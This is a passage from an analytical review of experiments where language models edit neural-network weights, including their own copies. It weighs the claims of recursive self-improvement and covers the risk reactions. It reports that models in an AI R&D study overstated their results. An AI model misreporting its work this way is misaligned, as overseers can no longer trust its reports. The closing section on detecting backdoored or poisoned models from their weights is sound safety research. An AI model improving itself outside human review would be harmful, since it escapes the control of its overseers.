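### Why the curve rises

Fan and colleagues also plot the accuracy of "the model in use" over the eight sessions. It rises from 57.2% to 57.8% and then 61.3%, stays there for five sessions, and ends at 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, and the sessions differed only in their random seeds. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one rather than building on it, so the rise does not show a model improving itself step by step.

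The order of the sessions was therefore arbitrary, and only one of the six possible orders of the three edits gives a curve that rises every time. The rule keeps the newest edit rather than the best, so if session 8 had come first and session 1 second, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 57.8%. The curve shows the best edit so far only because the three happened to come in ascending order of accuracy.

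The final check couldn't have identified the best edit either. Sessions 1 and 8 got the same score on it, and session 2 scored much higher. Keeping the edit with the highest check score would have given 61.3%. The check used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may be why it predicted the results at 16,384 so poorly.

The wording changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, Fan and colleagues describe "each edit replacing the last", which is accurate. The second version, from 19 November, has "each edit improving on the last", which is true of the three scores but suggests that the edits accumulate. There, they also say that the result is the first of its kind to their knowledge, and call self-rewriting a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement. The headline gain is 6.6 points in both versions.

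Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did let edits accumulate. They ran five rounds on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, the current model wrote eight candidate edits, and the software tested them on 500 problems that the model couldn't see. If the best candidate beat the current model, the software merged it into the weights, and the edited model wrote the next round's candidates. The first four rounds added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on these problems, and the fifth added nothing.

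Some of that is due to selection, since the best of eight candidates is likely to have scored well partly by luck. The gain of 0.10 points amounts to 2 answers out of 2,000. On a separate set of 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for this increase. They also didn't run a version in which the original model wrote every edit, so it is unclear whether the edited models were any better at editing.

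### Answers that finish in time

Nearly all of the improvement in Fan and colleagues' two best sessions comes from answers that no longer run out of tokens. They report the first and third rows of this table, and the other two follow from them (all figures are percentages):

| | Original | Session 2 | Session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens | 33.6 | 28.8 | 26.1 |
| Finished | 66.4 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
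| Correct | 57.2 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Correct among finished answers | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 |

The last row barely changes. Session 8's edit raises the share of answers that finish by 7.5 points. If 86.1% of those extra answers are correct, accuracy should rise by 6.5 points, and it rose by 6.6. The extra answers may come from harder problems, in which case keeping the same accuracy would be a small achievement. But nothing here suggests that the model learned new mathematics, and the result resembles Astra's edit in that respect.

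The underlying fault was different, though. Only 5.6% of the original 27B model's answers were loops, so most of the answers that ran out of tokens weren't repeating themselves. Some would probably have finished with a higher limit. The limit was 16,384 tokens, half of what Qwen recommends for most queries to the 0.8B model. Running the original 27B model with a limit of 32,768 would show how much of the gain a user could get by letting it run longer.

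Even if the answer is "all of it", the edit would still be useful, because reaching the same result in fewer tokens takes less compute. Fan and colleagues stress that once the edit is in the weights, it adds no compute to generating a response.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed attempt at self-improvement is hard to interpret, because there may have been no good edit to find. Fan and colleagues therefore also created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise. Each row determines one of the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The undamaged model did the reasoning, and all its tools showed it the damaged copy. It was told that some values were corrupt, but not which ones.

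The damaged copy got all 64 of its practice problems wrong. The values in the residual stream grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, so the model looked for the fault in the earliest layers, but edits there didn't help. It then wrote code to compare the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median weight size. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in layer 30's matrix and at most 162 times the median in every other matrix.

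The model first capped weights at five times the median, but more answers then ran out of tokens. It raised the cap to 15 times the median, or 0.108 in layer 30. With this cap, a weight of 5.3 becomes 0.108, −2 becomes −0.108, and 0.05 stays the same. The model applied the same rule to 19 matrices in layers 0 to 10 because it had concluded that the corruption was widespread.

That conclusion was wrong and costly. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 unseen problems:

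| Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Full repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Repair of layer 30 only | 55.0% |
| Repair of the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |

Capping the one damaged matrix would have restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The other 19 changes lowered accuracy by 22 points, presumably because undamaged matrices contain some large weights that the model needs.

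The repaired rows are still noise, unrelated to the original weights, but their overall size has dropped from over 200 times that of the original rows to about ten times. A test that Fan and colleagues ran beforehand helps explain why this was enough. Noise 20 times as large as normal weights had no visible effect on the model, and noise 60 times as large had little. They had to raise the noise to 200 times to break the model.

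The fault was conspicuous in this test. Damage strong enough to disable the model also left weights that stood out by a factor of almost nine, so a script that ranked the matrices by this ratio would have put layer 30 at the top. The model still deserves credit for coming up with the ratio, since nobody had suggested it. It could have opened the undamaged weights on disk, but Fan and colleagues checked every code run and found that it never did.

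They then tried the repaired copy on six image benchmarks, although the model had tested its repair only on written mathematics:

| Benchmark | Undamaged | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 86% | 3% | 67% |
| MathVerse | 76% | 0% | 55% |
| MMStar | 73% | 4% | 60% |
| HallusionBench | 89% | 14% | 69% |
| POPE | 89% | 23% | 81% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93% | 0% | 89% |
| All six | 84.3% | 7.3% | 70.2% |

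The repaired copy reaches 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy on these image benchmarks and 56% on the text problems. Both abstracts emphasize the image results. Some recovery on images was to be expected, because text and images both pass through layer 30 and a fault there disrupts both. The results confirm that the model fixed the underlying fault rather than finding a trick that works only on mathematics problems.

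### Does the ability emerge with scale?

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought that the paper by Fan and colleagues might one day count as "a major turning point", and picked out the finding that self-repair improves with size. Fan and colleagues go further and say that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. This is how each size did in its session with the 16,384-token limit, and in its attempt to repair a damaged copy:

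| Model | Code runs that failed | Edit to its own weights | Damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | None | 0% (no edit) |
| 4B | 12% | Solved no problems, withdrawn | 0% |
| 9B | 37% | Submitted, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27B | 25% | No clear benefit, withdrawn | 33.0% |

The smaller models failed in different ways. The 2B model could rarely write working code, and at one point described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and in each one the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems while the edited version solved none. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.

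The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its paired tests could never show a loss. In its repair session, its code printed a number that identified the damaged matrix, but the model didn't comment on it. The spread of that matrix's weights was about eight times that of any other.

These details are better evidence of a difference in skill than the scores are. The 4B and 9B models had working tools and informative results but didn't use them properly, whereas the 27B model usually changed its plan when a test went badly.

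The scores alone are weak evidence because each smaller model had only one complete session of each kind. The 27B model produced a clearly better edit in only two of eight sessions under the stricter rules, and a 9B model with the same success rate would have a 75% chance of failing in a single session. The table also shows that none of the four sizes improved itself when all had the same token limit. The 27B model succeeded only after Fan and colleagues gave it a setup with faster tests, which they didn't offer to the others. The repair is a fairer comparison because every size had the same conditions, but it also rests on one session per model.

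"Emerges" may also be the wrong word. Fan and colleagues score the sessions by how many of six steps a model completes, such as writing code that runs and acting on test results. On their own weights, the four sizes complete 0, 3, 4 and 6 steps. The rise is gradual, though without a model between 9B and 27B, we can't tell whether the last part is sudden. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that control a robot, where only a 27B model kept an edit. Its models also all came from one family, so it doesn't show whether other families do the same.

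Ling and colleagues ran the best test of the claim by having Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is smaller than any of these models, edit itself. Its best edits raised its score on GSM8K from 11.8% to 62.2% and on MATH-500 from 7.0% to 32.2%. One of the strongest edited models on MATH-500, which scored 24.2%, differed from the original in only 16 numbers, which set how fast the first Gated DeltaNet layer's state decays.

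The small model's proposals showed little understanding of the task. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated earlier ones or broke a rule in the prompt. When the list of matrices was in layer order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer on the list, compared with 2.9% when the list was shuffled. One edit came with the explanation "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from a practice problem.

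The gains came from software that tested every proposed edit and kept those that raised the score. On GSM8K, random edits did as well as the model's own under the same rules, with a best score of 32.8% compared with 31.9% for the model's. On MATH-500, random edits produced no improvement with the same budget, while the model's own edits reached 17.3%. Ling and colleagues also tried an editor that always kept its original weights, and on average it did about as well as one that applied its edits to itself.

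This contradicts Fan and colleagues' claim if self-rewriting means only that a model's own edits improve it. The 0.8B model loops on most problems, so it is unusually easy to improve, but the 4B and 9B models had no software to discard their bad edits. The two studies are more consistent about what the larger model adds. Fan and colleagues describe it as "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself", and in Ling and colleagues' setup the software supplied that experiment. Testing the 4B and 9B models with the same automatic selection, alongside random edits, would show how much of the difference between the sizes remains.

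## Whether direct editing could replace training

Takehi and colleagues predict that weights will soon be "natively optimized by LLMs that deliberately reason about their weights". The language models would take over from optimizers such as Adam, which has been the default since 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the slope, m, and of the squared slope, s. At each step it changes the weight by:

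change = −η × m / √s

Here η is the step size. If one weight's slope is always 10 and another's is always 0.01, m/√s is 1 for both, so both move by η. If a slope keeps switching between 10 and −10, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves. Muon applies a comparable rule to whole matrices. Neither rule uses knowledge of what a weight is for, which Takehi and colleagues want language models to supply.

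A language model couldn't choose every change individually, because ten thousand training steps on 800 million weights make eight trillion changes. It would have to write formulas or programs that each set many weights, as Astra did with Qwen. The prediction is therefore easiest to defend for small repairs and hardest to defend for creating a large model from scratch.

### Few examples and a readable result

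One argument for direct editing is that it needs little data. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested this by giving language models and ordinary training the same 16 examples of simple tasks, such as finding opposites, naming capitals and doubling numbers. The network to be changed, Qwen2.5-0.5B, does these tasks well when the examples are in its prompt. Without them, it usually just copies the input. The aim was to change its weights so that it no longer needed the examples:

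| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 0.3% |
| Original model, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Edited by Astra | 92.6% |
| Edited by Astra, using no other examples | 81.0% |
| Adam on all weights | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 87.9% |

LoRA is the usual way to train an adapter of two thin matrices without changing the original weights. Astra did slightly better than either kind of training, but it had already learned what opposites are and could write extra examples for itself. It fell behind when Skianis and Likas prohibited it from writing them. Training can benefit from the same knowledge, since LoRA reached 90.7% when they added examples written by the editing models.

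The researchers also deleted the answers from the 16 examples and told Gemini 4 Argon only what the task was. Gemini supplied its own answers, and its 14 finished edits averaged 94% on new items. Including the four unfinished runs lowers the average to 83%.

The edits were often easier to explain than trained changes. In most runs, the editing model measured how the 16 examples shift the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the network. The simplest version uses a single MLP unit, which multiplies two measurements of how well the current vector matches the expected prompt format. A match of 1 adds the whole shift, and a match of 0.1 adds about 1% of it. A person can read off when the unit acts and what it adds.

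Skianis and Likas then tested whether the readable part of each edit produced its effect. In 37 of 47 edits, that part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five of the others, the unit was present but different changes produced the result, so a plausible explanation of an edit still needs testing. They conclude that in their study the method "adds legibility, not accuracy".

### Changes that small steps miss

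Gradient descent adjusts a weight only when a small change to it would affect the loss. Suppose a hidden unit computes r(x − 5), where r again replaces negative numbers with zero, and x never exceeds 4. The unit always outputs zero, even after a small change to its bias. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the unit unchanged, even if a bias of −2 might make it useful. Someone who understands the unit can change the bias directly. The car that had to reverse before its jump presented a similar problem, because small changes to its behaviour brought no reward.

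*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) provides the best evidence that writing weights can go further than training. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exact multiplication into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The agents could run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but the finished models multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly and got every answer right on a sealed test of the lengths the agents had never run. A LoRA trained on the same practice problems, with as many examples as the agents' budget allowed, scored 1.3%.

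Addition shows where the LoRA breaks down. The practice problems had up to 12 digits:

| Digits | LoRA | Written weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 13–20 | 13.0% | 100% |
| 21–30 | 0.0% | 100% |

The LoRA learned to add numbers of the lengths it was trained on, while the agents wrote a procedure that also works for longer numbers. The procedure may lose a carry that has to pass through five to eight consecutive columns in which the digits add up to 9, but random test problems rarely contain such a run.

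Rivadeneira Quintero's agents left most of the existing weights unchanged and added new parts. One multiplication module has 100 attention heads and 6,252 MLP neurons. A gate multiplies the output of each added group by zero unless the prompt has the right form, so the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, the model's predictions didn't change.

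This goes beyond Astra's repair of Qwen, which brought out an ability the model already had. But it is still compilation, since multiplication has a known algorithm and the agents' manual described a design that had worked in earlier sessions. The manual gave no design for two simpler tasks, following directions and evaluating logical expressions, and seven of the ten sessions on Qwen still produced a module that scored 100%. However, most of what language models learn is less like multiplication than like writing a good essay, for which nobody has an algorithm.

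Alex Zhang, one of the MIT researchers, has a more ambitious idea of filling in the weights of a new architecture from already trained models. A new design normally starts from random weights, so testing it properly requires an expensive training run. If a language model could work out what the parts of an old network do and write equivalents for the new one, researchers could start from a working model.

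The MIT experiments didn't test this, because Astra wrote its networks from the rules of games. The nearest existing work is the Neural Dynamics Group's *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), a trained generator that produces complete weights for several standard architectures, including the language model BERT. Such a generator learns from already trained networks, which don't exist for a new architecture. For Zhang's idea to work, a model would have to reason about what carries over to the new architecture.

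### Source code and patches

Goedecke expects AI to speed up research "by improving *training*, not by magically tweaking model weights directly". He compares trained weights to machine code, and the data and training code to source code. Programmers sometimes patch machine code, but the patch is lost the next time someone compiles the source. Similarly, Astra's edit fits one version of one model. If Alibaba trains a successor with the same fault, someone has to find the new model's loop direction and make a new edit. Better training data could prevent the fault in every later version.

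People patch machine code when they don't have the source, and most users of open models are in a similar position because they have the weights but not the original training data. This suggests that direct editing could make sense for them, but it has to compete with fine-tuning, which they can still do.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, compared the two on spatial problems. One task gives an observer's position and heading and asks whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In another, called StepGame, the model has to combine several statements about where things are. They tested Astra's published edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, then trained a very small LoRA on top of it with 7,168 worked solutions. They also tested two tasks that the LoRA hadn't practised:

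| Task | Original | Astra's edit | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark direction | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| StepGame | 19% | 34% | 99% |
| Which point on a map is closer? | 10% | 94% | 0–2% |
| Which product is more similar? | 13% | 92% | 0–2% |

Training was far better at teaching the two target tasks. Astra's edit let the model finish its answers about landmarks, but it scored 22%, which is no better than guessing among four possible answers. Yang and colleagues also asked Astra to improve the edited model on these two tasks, and its new edit did no better than a random change.

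Training made the model lose its ability to do the other two tasks. The LoRA had learned to respond to paired numbers with a StepGame solution, so when asked which of two points was closer, the model answered with something like "upper-right". Yang and colleagues suggest that mixing other kinds of problems into the training data might prevent this, but they haven't tried it.

These results seem to conflict with Rivadeneira Quintero's on whether writing weights can add a skill. The landmark task also has a short exact algorithm, so agents that can add gated parts might well be able to write it. But Yang and colleagues limited their edits to 0.1% of the existing weights. A language model's success may therefore depend as much on which changes it is allowed to make as on how well it understands the network.

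### Time and money

The closest comparison between Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B and training is by Syed, who used gradient descent to adjust small numbers of weights in the same model. The training data were Qwen's own correct answers to MATH training problems, written with thinking mode off and rearranged into the format of thinking mode. With 1,398 trainable weights, the results under the MIT settings were:

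| | Astra's edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 20.3 hours | 6.8 minutes |
| MATH-500, about 4,000 tokens | 6.7% | 39.5% |
| MATH-500, 32,768 tokens | 52.1% | 45.7% |
| Average answer length | 21,966 tokens | 6,861 tokens |

Astra's edit scores 6.4 points higher than the trained edit when answers can be very long, but the trained edit leads by far more when they must be shorter. The trained edit's answers also cost about a third as much to produce, and over many thousands of answers that saving would matter more than the cost of making either edit.

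The 6.8 minutes don't include generating the training answers, which took almost an hour on one graphics processor. The whole project, including failed runs, cost about $49. Syed got nearly the same improvement from just 50 examples and 1.9 minutes of training, so training also needed little data to fix this fault. Astra based its loop direction on only eight short texts, but it tested its edits on thousands of practice answers.

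In Syed's controls, training 139,750 weights in random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, worked as well as training the ones with the steepest slopes. Training only 1,398 weights in random positions had almost no effect. Astra's edit, which changed 0.016% of Qwen, is therefore less precise than its size suggests, since training can stop the loops through almost any set of weights that large.

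A rough token count suggests that Syed's training run used far less computation than Astra's budget allowed. The run processed about 5.8 million tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. That is as much computation as generating about 17 million tokens, or fewer than three batches of 200 full-length answers. Astra had a budget of 50 batches, and its own reasoning used further computing power in OpenAI's data centres.

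Direct editing isn't always this expensive. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, each run cost about $1 with Astra and between $4 and $7 with the other editing models. Rivadeneira Quintero's sessions could last up to 12 hours, and five of 50 ended without a module. Unsuccessful sessions add to the cost of each success. When Fan and colleagues had a 27B model edit itself, it needed four sessions on average for each clear improvement.

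Nobody appears to have compared Astra's edit with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-0.8B on the same GSM8K and MATH practice problems, using as much computation as Astra's run. Syed left out GSM8K, used far less computation, and trained only a small share of the weights in most runs. One larger LoRA, which changed 409 million weights, scored 41.0% with a 4,096-token limit, no better than the small edits.

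Syed's 1,398-weight edit gets 87.6% of answers to finish, but only 52.2% of those are right. A longer run of reinforcement learning on full-length answers might correct some of the mistakes, or the model may be too small for that. If such a run clearly beat 52.1%, there would be little practical reason to use Astra for this repair.

### A language model made mostly of tables

Most of the work so far changes finished models or writes tiny ones. In late November, Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* described a language model in which a program fills over 97% of the stored data without gradient descent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon designed the program, which turns 31.8 billion tokens of educational web text into 7.96 GiB of tables. Gradient descent then trains a transformer with 103 million weights on another 10 billion tokens, while the tables stay fixed.

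A simple table might record which word follows "peanut". If "butter" follows it 60 times out of 100, the table lists "butter" as a suggestion with a score based on that count. Kim's model has 18 such sources of suggestions. Five use the last one to five tokens, and others skip words, group synonyms, link related concepts or apply explicit rules. Four use the document the model is processing. The transformer receives these suggestions after its fourth layer and again at its output, and training determines how much weight it gives each source.

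Kim measured the benefit with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n words that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time, so lower is better. Kim's model has a perplexity of 46.4 on new documents, compared with 52.1 for the same transformer without tables. Kim estimates that a network without tables would need to be about 1.5 times larger to match this. Average accuracy on ten other tests rose by 1.2 points.

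The two models have the same number of trained weights, but the comparison still favours the tables. They contain statistics from 31.8 billion tokens that the plain transformer was not trained on. They also take up about 40 times as much storage as the transformer, enough for roughly four billion ordinary weights. Counting words takes much less compute than training on them, so the tables could still be worthwhile. Training the plain transformer on all 41.8 billion tokens would show how much of the gain comes from the extra text.

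Gemini designed a procedure for counting and the text determined the values in the tables, so Gemini didn't reason about the individual numbers. Tables of word sequences were the standard language models long before neural networks replaced them. Kim's system is therefore closer to compiling statistics than to what Takehi and colleagues predict, and it still relies on gradient descent to make the tables useful. But it suggests that a language model could write the parts that counting can fill, while training handles the rest.

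Kim also wanted to add facts after training. Writing them into the tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are usually the same for every question. For example, if a table uses only the last three tokens of "What is the capital of France? Answer:", its input doesn't include "France".

A separate edit layer avoids this problem by storing each fact as a record with the subject, the answer and a key, which is the model's internal vector at the point where the answer should come. A record takes effect only if its subject appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the key. The layer then raises the score of each answer token in turn above the scores of all other tokens.

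Kim added 10,000 facts this way, at about 12 milliseconds each. The model answered 99.9% of questions about them correctly, and 97.4% when the questions were reworded. Its answers to 98.2% of unrelated questions stayed the same, and its perplexity hardly changed. Models trained on the facts with fine-tuning or LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of them, and their perplexity rose above 1,000, which means the training had practically ruined them.

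The edit layer works more like a database than an edit to the network's weights. People can read, correct or delete its records, which is an advantage over both training and Astra's kind of editing. But a question that refers to France only as "the country where the Louvre is" wouldn't trigger the record, because the word "France" is missing. A system that looks up facts in a database and adds them to the prompt would be a fairer baseline than fine-tuning.

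## What the experiments imply for recursive self-improvement

Language models that can improve other networks might eventually improve themselves, and the improved versions might be better at it still. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic version of this argument. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Applied to weight editing, the argument has five steps:

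1. A model can improve a weaker model.
2. It can improve a model as capable as itself.
3. It can improve itself.
4. The gains from successive edits add up.
5. Each gain makes the next one easier to achieve.

If only the first four are true, models improve at a steady or slowing pace. Progress speeds up only if each gain also helps with the next one.

### How far the experiments got

| Step | Closest experiment | Outcome |
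|---|---|---|
| Improve a weaker model | Astra edits Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 270M | Stopped most of Qwen's loops, failed on Gemma |
| Improve an equal, or itself | Fan and colleagues have Qwen3.5-27B edit a copy of itself | 3 clear improvements in 12 attempts |
| Add up gains | Zhang and Li run five rounds on Qwen3.8-27B | 1.45 points on separate problems |
| Make the next gain easier | Ling and colleagues compare an editor that applies its own edits with one that doesn't | No difference on average |

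Improving an equal and improving itself are in the same row of the table because the 27B model edited a copy of itself and kept its original weights. The copy becomes the editor only if someone loads it for the next session. Fan and colleagues list this as a future direction and suggest that the edited model could study its own edit.

Even the evidence for improving a weaker model is narrow. Astra repaired a fault that its prompt had mentioned, and the agents in WeightBench couldn't patch language models. None of these experiments involved editing a frontier model. Outsiders can't test whether Astra could improve itself, because OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's weights.

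The gains from the successful edits of Qwen models are also limited, because the edits mostly help a model finish its answers. When the original 27B model finishes, it is right about 86% of the time. If an edit made it finish every answer with the same accuracy, it would score about 86%, and no further edit of this kind could raise the score. The real limit is probably lower, since the unfinished answers are likely to be those to harder problems. Repairing faults is useful, but each repair leaves fewer to fix.

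Whether gains speed up or die out depends on how each compares with the one before. Suppose the first edit adds 6 points on a scale with no upper limit, and each later edit adds q times as much as the previous one:

| q | The fifth edit adds | Total after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12.4 | 156 |

When q is below 1, the total never exceeds 6 / (1 − q), which is 12 for q = 0.5. Recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires q to stay above 1. The gains in Zhang and Li's five rounds mostly shrank, which fits a q below 1 better, but they were too small and noisy to estimate q.

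Mistakes can add up too. Fan and colleagues contrast their method with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their model relies on tests with a limited number of problems, and such tests can miss damage to skills they don't cover. If 5% of accepted edits did unnoticed damage, the chance of at least one such edit among 20 would be:

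1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Almost nothing is known about whether one gain makes the next easier. Ling and colleagues' comparison is directly relevant, but their 0.8B model showed little understanding of the task with or without its edits. A higher mathematics score isn't enough evidence either, because editing a network also requires designing experiments and interpreting results.

A better test would have the original 27B model and its improved version each edit the same target many times. The target must be the same because a model that has already been repaired has fewer faults left to find. If the original succeeds in 25% of sessions and the improved version in 50%, then by a standard calculation, about 58 sessions with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sessions that produced Fan and colleagues' largest gains took a few hours each on one graphics processor, so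 the whole test would take several hundred processor-hours, which a university group could afford.

### Reactions to the risk

Maxime Fournes heads PauseAI, a group that wants frontier AI development to stop until it is proven safe and under democratic control. He responded on the day the MIT post appeared. According to Franzen, Fournes thinks successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress. Franzen similarly writes that the approach could speed up AI development by letting capable models modify other models and eventually themselves.

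This concern depends on what "successful" means. Weight editing would speed up progress if it took fewer resources than training or could produce improvements that training can't. It didn't take fewer resources for Qwen's loops, where Syed's short training run achieved much of the same result. The multiplication modules that Claude agents wrote into Qwen2.5-1.5B are a better reason for concern, because ordinary training on the same practice problems failed. But a module like this adds little to an AI system that can already use a calculator.

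Fan and colleagues are more hopeful, and call self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement". "Necessary" is too strong if recursive self-improvement means any AI system improving AI systems. Their own survey of earlier work includes agents that rewrite their own code and models that train on their own outputs, and neither edits weights by reasoning. The word fits better if they mean the future they describe, in which a model keeps learning as it works, with no separate training stage. But that is only one form recursive self-improvement could take.

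They also think that every new version a model makes of itself should go through a safety evaluation as well as a test of the task, and that a person should confirm it before anyone uses it. Their main results cover mathematics and images, so those results don't show what such a safety evaluation would find.

Goedecke says people are excited because a superhuman ability to improve language models could cause recursive self-improvement. He was impressed but hardly changed his expectations, because he thinks a competent human researcher could have done the same work. This is a good argument against calling the ability superhuman, but it doesn't rule out the risk. A company can run many copies of a model at once, day and night, so research could speed up considerably even if each copy can do only what a competent researcher can. Goedecke's lack of surprise also came partly from his already high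 opinion of current models, so it doesn't mean he thinks there is little to worry about.

Neither OpenAI nor Alibaba appears to have commented publicly on what the Qwen edit means for safety. The technical replies from Wang and colleagues, Barry and others dealt mostly with how the edit works and how new it is.

### AI research without weight editing

AI can speed up AI research in more ordinary ways, by writing training code, running experiments and proposing new methods. Most of the evidence from late 2026 concerns this kind of work, and it helps show how much further AI might speed up research by editing weights.

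METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure for its mainly software tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would rise about tenfold:

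2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

Astra's work on Qwen fits this trend, since it was a long technical project with a measurable result. But its 20.3 hours aren't comparable with METR's figure, because METR counts the time a person would need. The trend makes weight editing look marginal, because an agent that can carry out a project this long can choose whichever method works best, and that will often be training.

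Inventing a method is harder than carrying one out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave two models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to find a training method as good as one people had recently developed. Neither model had seen that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's benefit and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

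Astra's edit combined known techniques, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models struggled to come up with something new. Weight editing therefore looks like another task for AI researchers. If a shortage of new ideas is holding back training, there is no sign yet that editing weights directly would get around it.

Meanwhile, training itself has been improving faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict unseen OpenAI code after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this data that the prediction error had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

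The strongest reason to consider weight editing marginal for now is that the rapid gains are coming from training, which Takehi and colleagues expect weight editing to replace. The loss figures alone don't show how much AI contributed to these gains. If it contributed a lot, it did so by improving training, as Goedecke predicted.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that in October the company saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited an unusually good result for one Gemini model to more computing power and investment in its organisation. But The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that the lab's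 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. A model that writes code for its successor is helping to build it, even if gradient descent sets all of the successor's weights. So neither statement implies that weight editing plays a central role.

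Anthropic says a larger effect may come soon. In its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, it warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). The forecast covers AI's overall contribution, which could come entirely from better training.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If better methods matter more than larger training runs, a general way of editing weights that takes little compute could be valuable. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Weight editing still needs it, because the editor has to test its ideas by running the model. Astra had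 50 batches for a very small model, and each batch would take far more compute on a frontier model.

### Reading weights to find hidden faults

Takehi and colleagues think their results could matter a lot for interpretability as well as optimisation. Safety researchers would like to inspect a model before anyone uses it, because ordinary tests can miss faults that appear only in rare circumstances. For example, a model that reads weights might detect a backdoor without being given the trigger.

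The evidence for this is mixed. Astra couldn't identify a sycophantic model from its weights, but when Goworek and colleagues gave it small language models, it usually picked out a poisoned one. Choosing the worst of several models is also easier than an auditor's job, because an auditor may have just one model and no assurance that anything is wrong with it.

False alarms become a serious problem when faults are rare. The specially trained reader from Kabra and colleagues detected 94% of the simplest backdoors and wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks. Suppose someone used a reader with the same error rates on 10,000 models, 100 of which had backdoors:

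| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 94 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,074 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models, or 4.5%, would have a backdoor. The reader would still help, because auditors could find nearly all the models with backdoors by examining about a fifth of the total. But a flag would only justify further investigation, not prove that a model has a backdoor.

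Willison's laptop experiment is encouraging in one respect, because if a small open model can read simple networks, audits may not have to depend on the company that built the network or on any frontier developer. So far, the evidence covers only game networks with labelled inputs.

Finding a fault is also easier than knowing that an edit has removed it. Syed's trained edit showed that the same behaviour can have more than one control. A safety team might remove the direction associated with a harmful behaviour, see the behaviour disappear in tests, and miss another path that still produces it. Testing the edited model on new prompts would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

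Fan and colleagues think the way their model makes changes has an advantage for oversight. Each edit is a short program that names the weights it alters, so people can read it, compare it with other edits and undo it, much as programmers do with changes to source code. A training run changes millions of weights without producing a comparable explanation.

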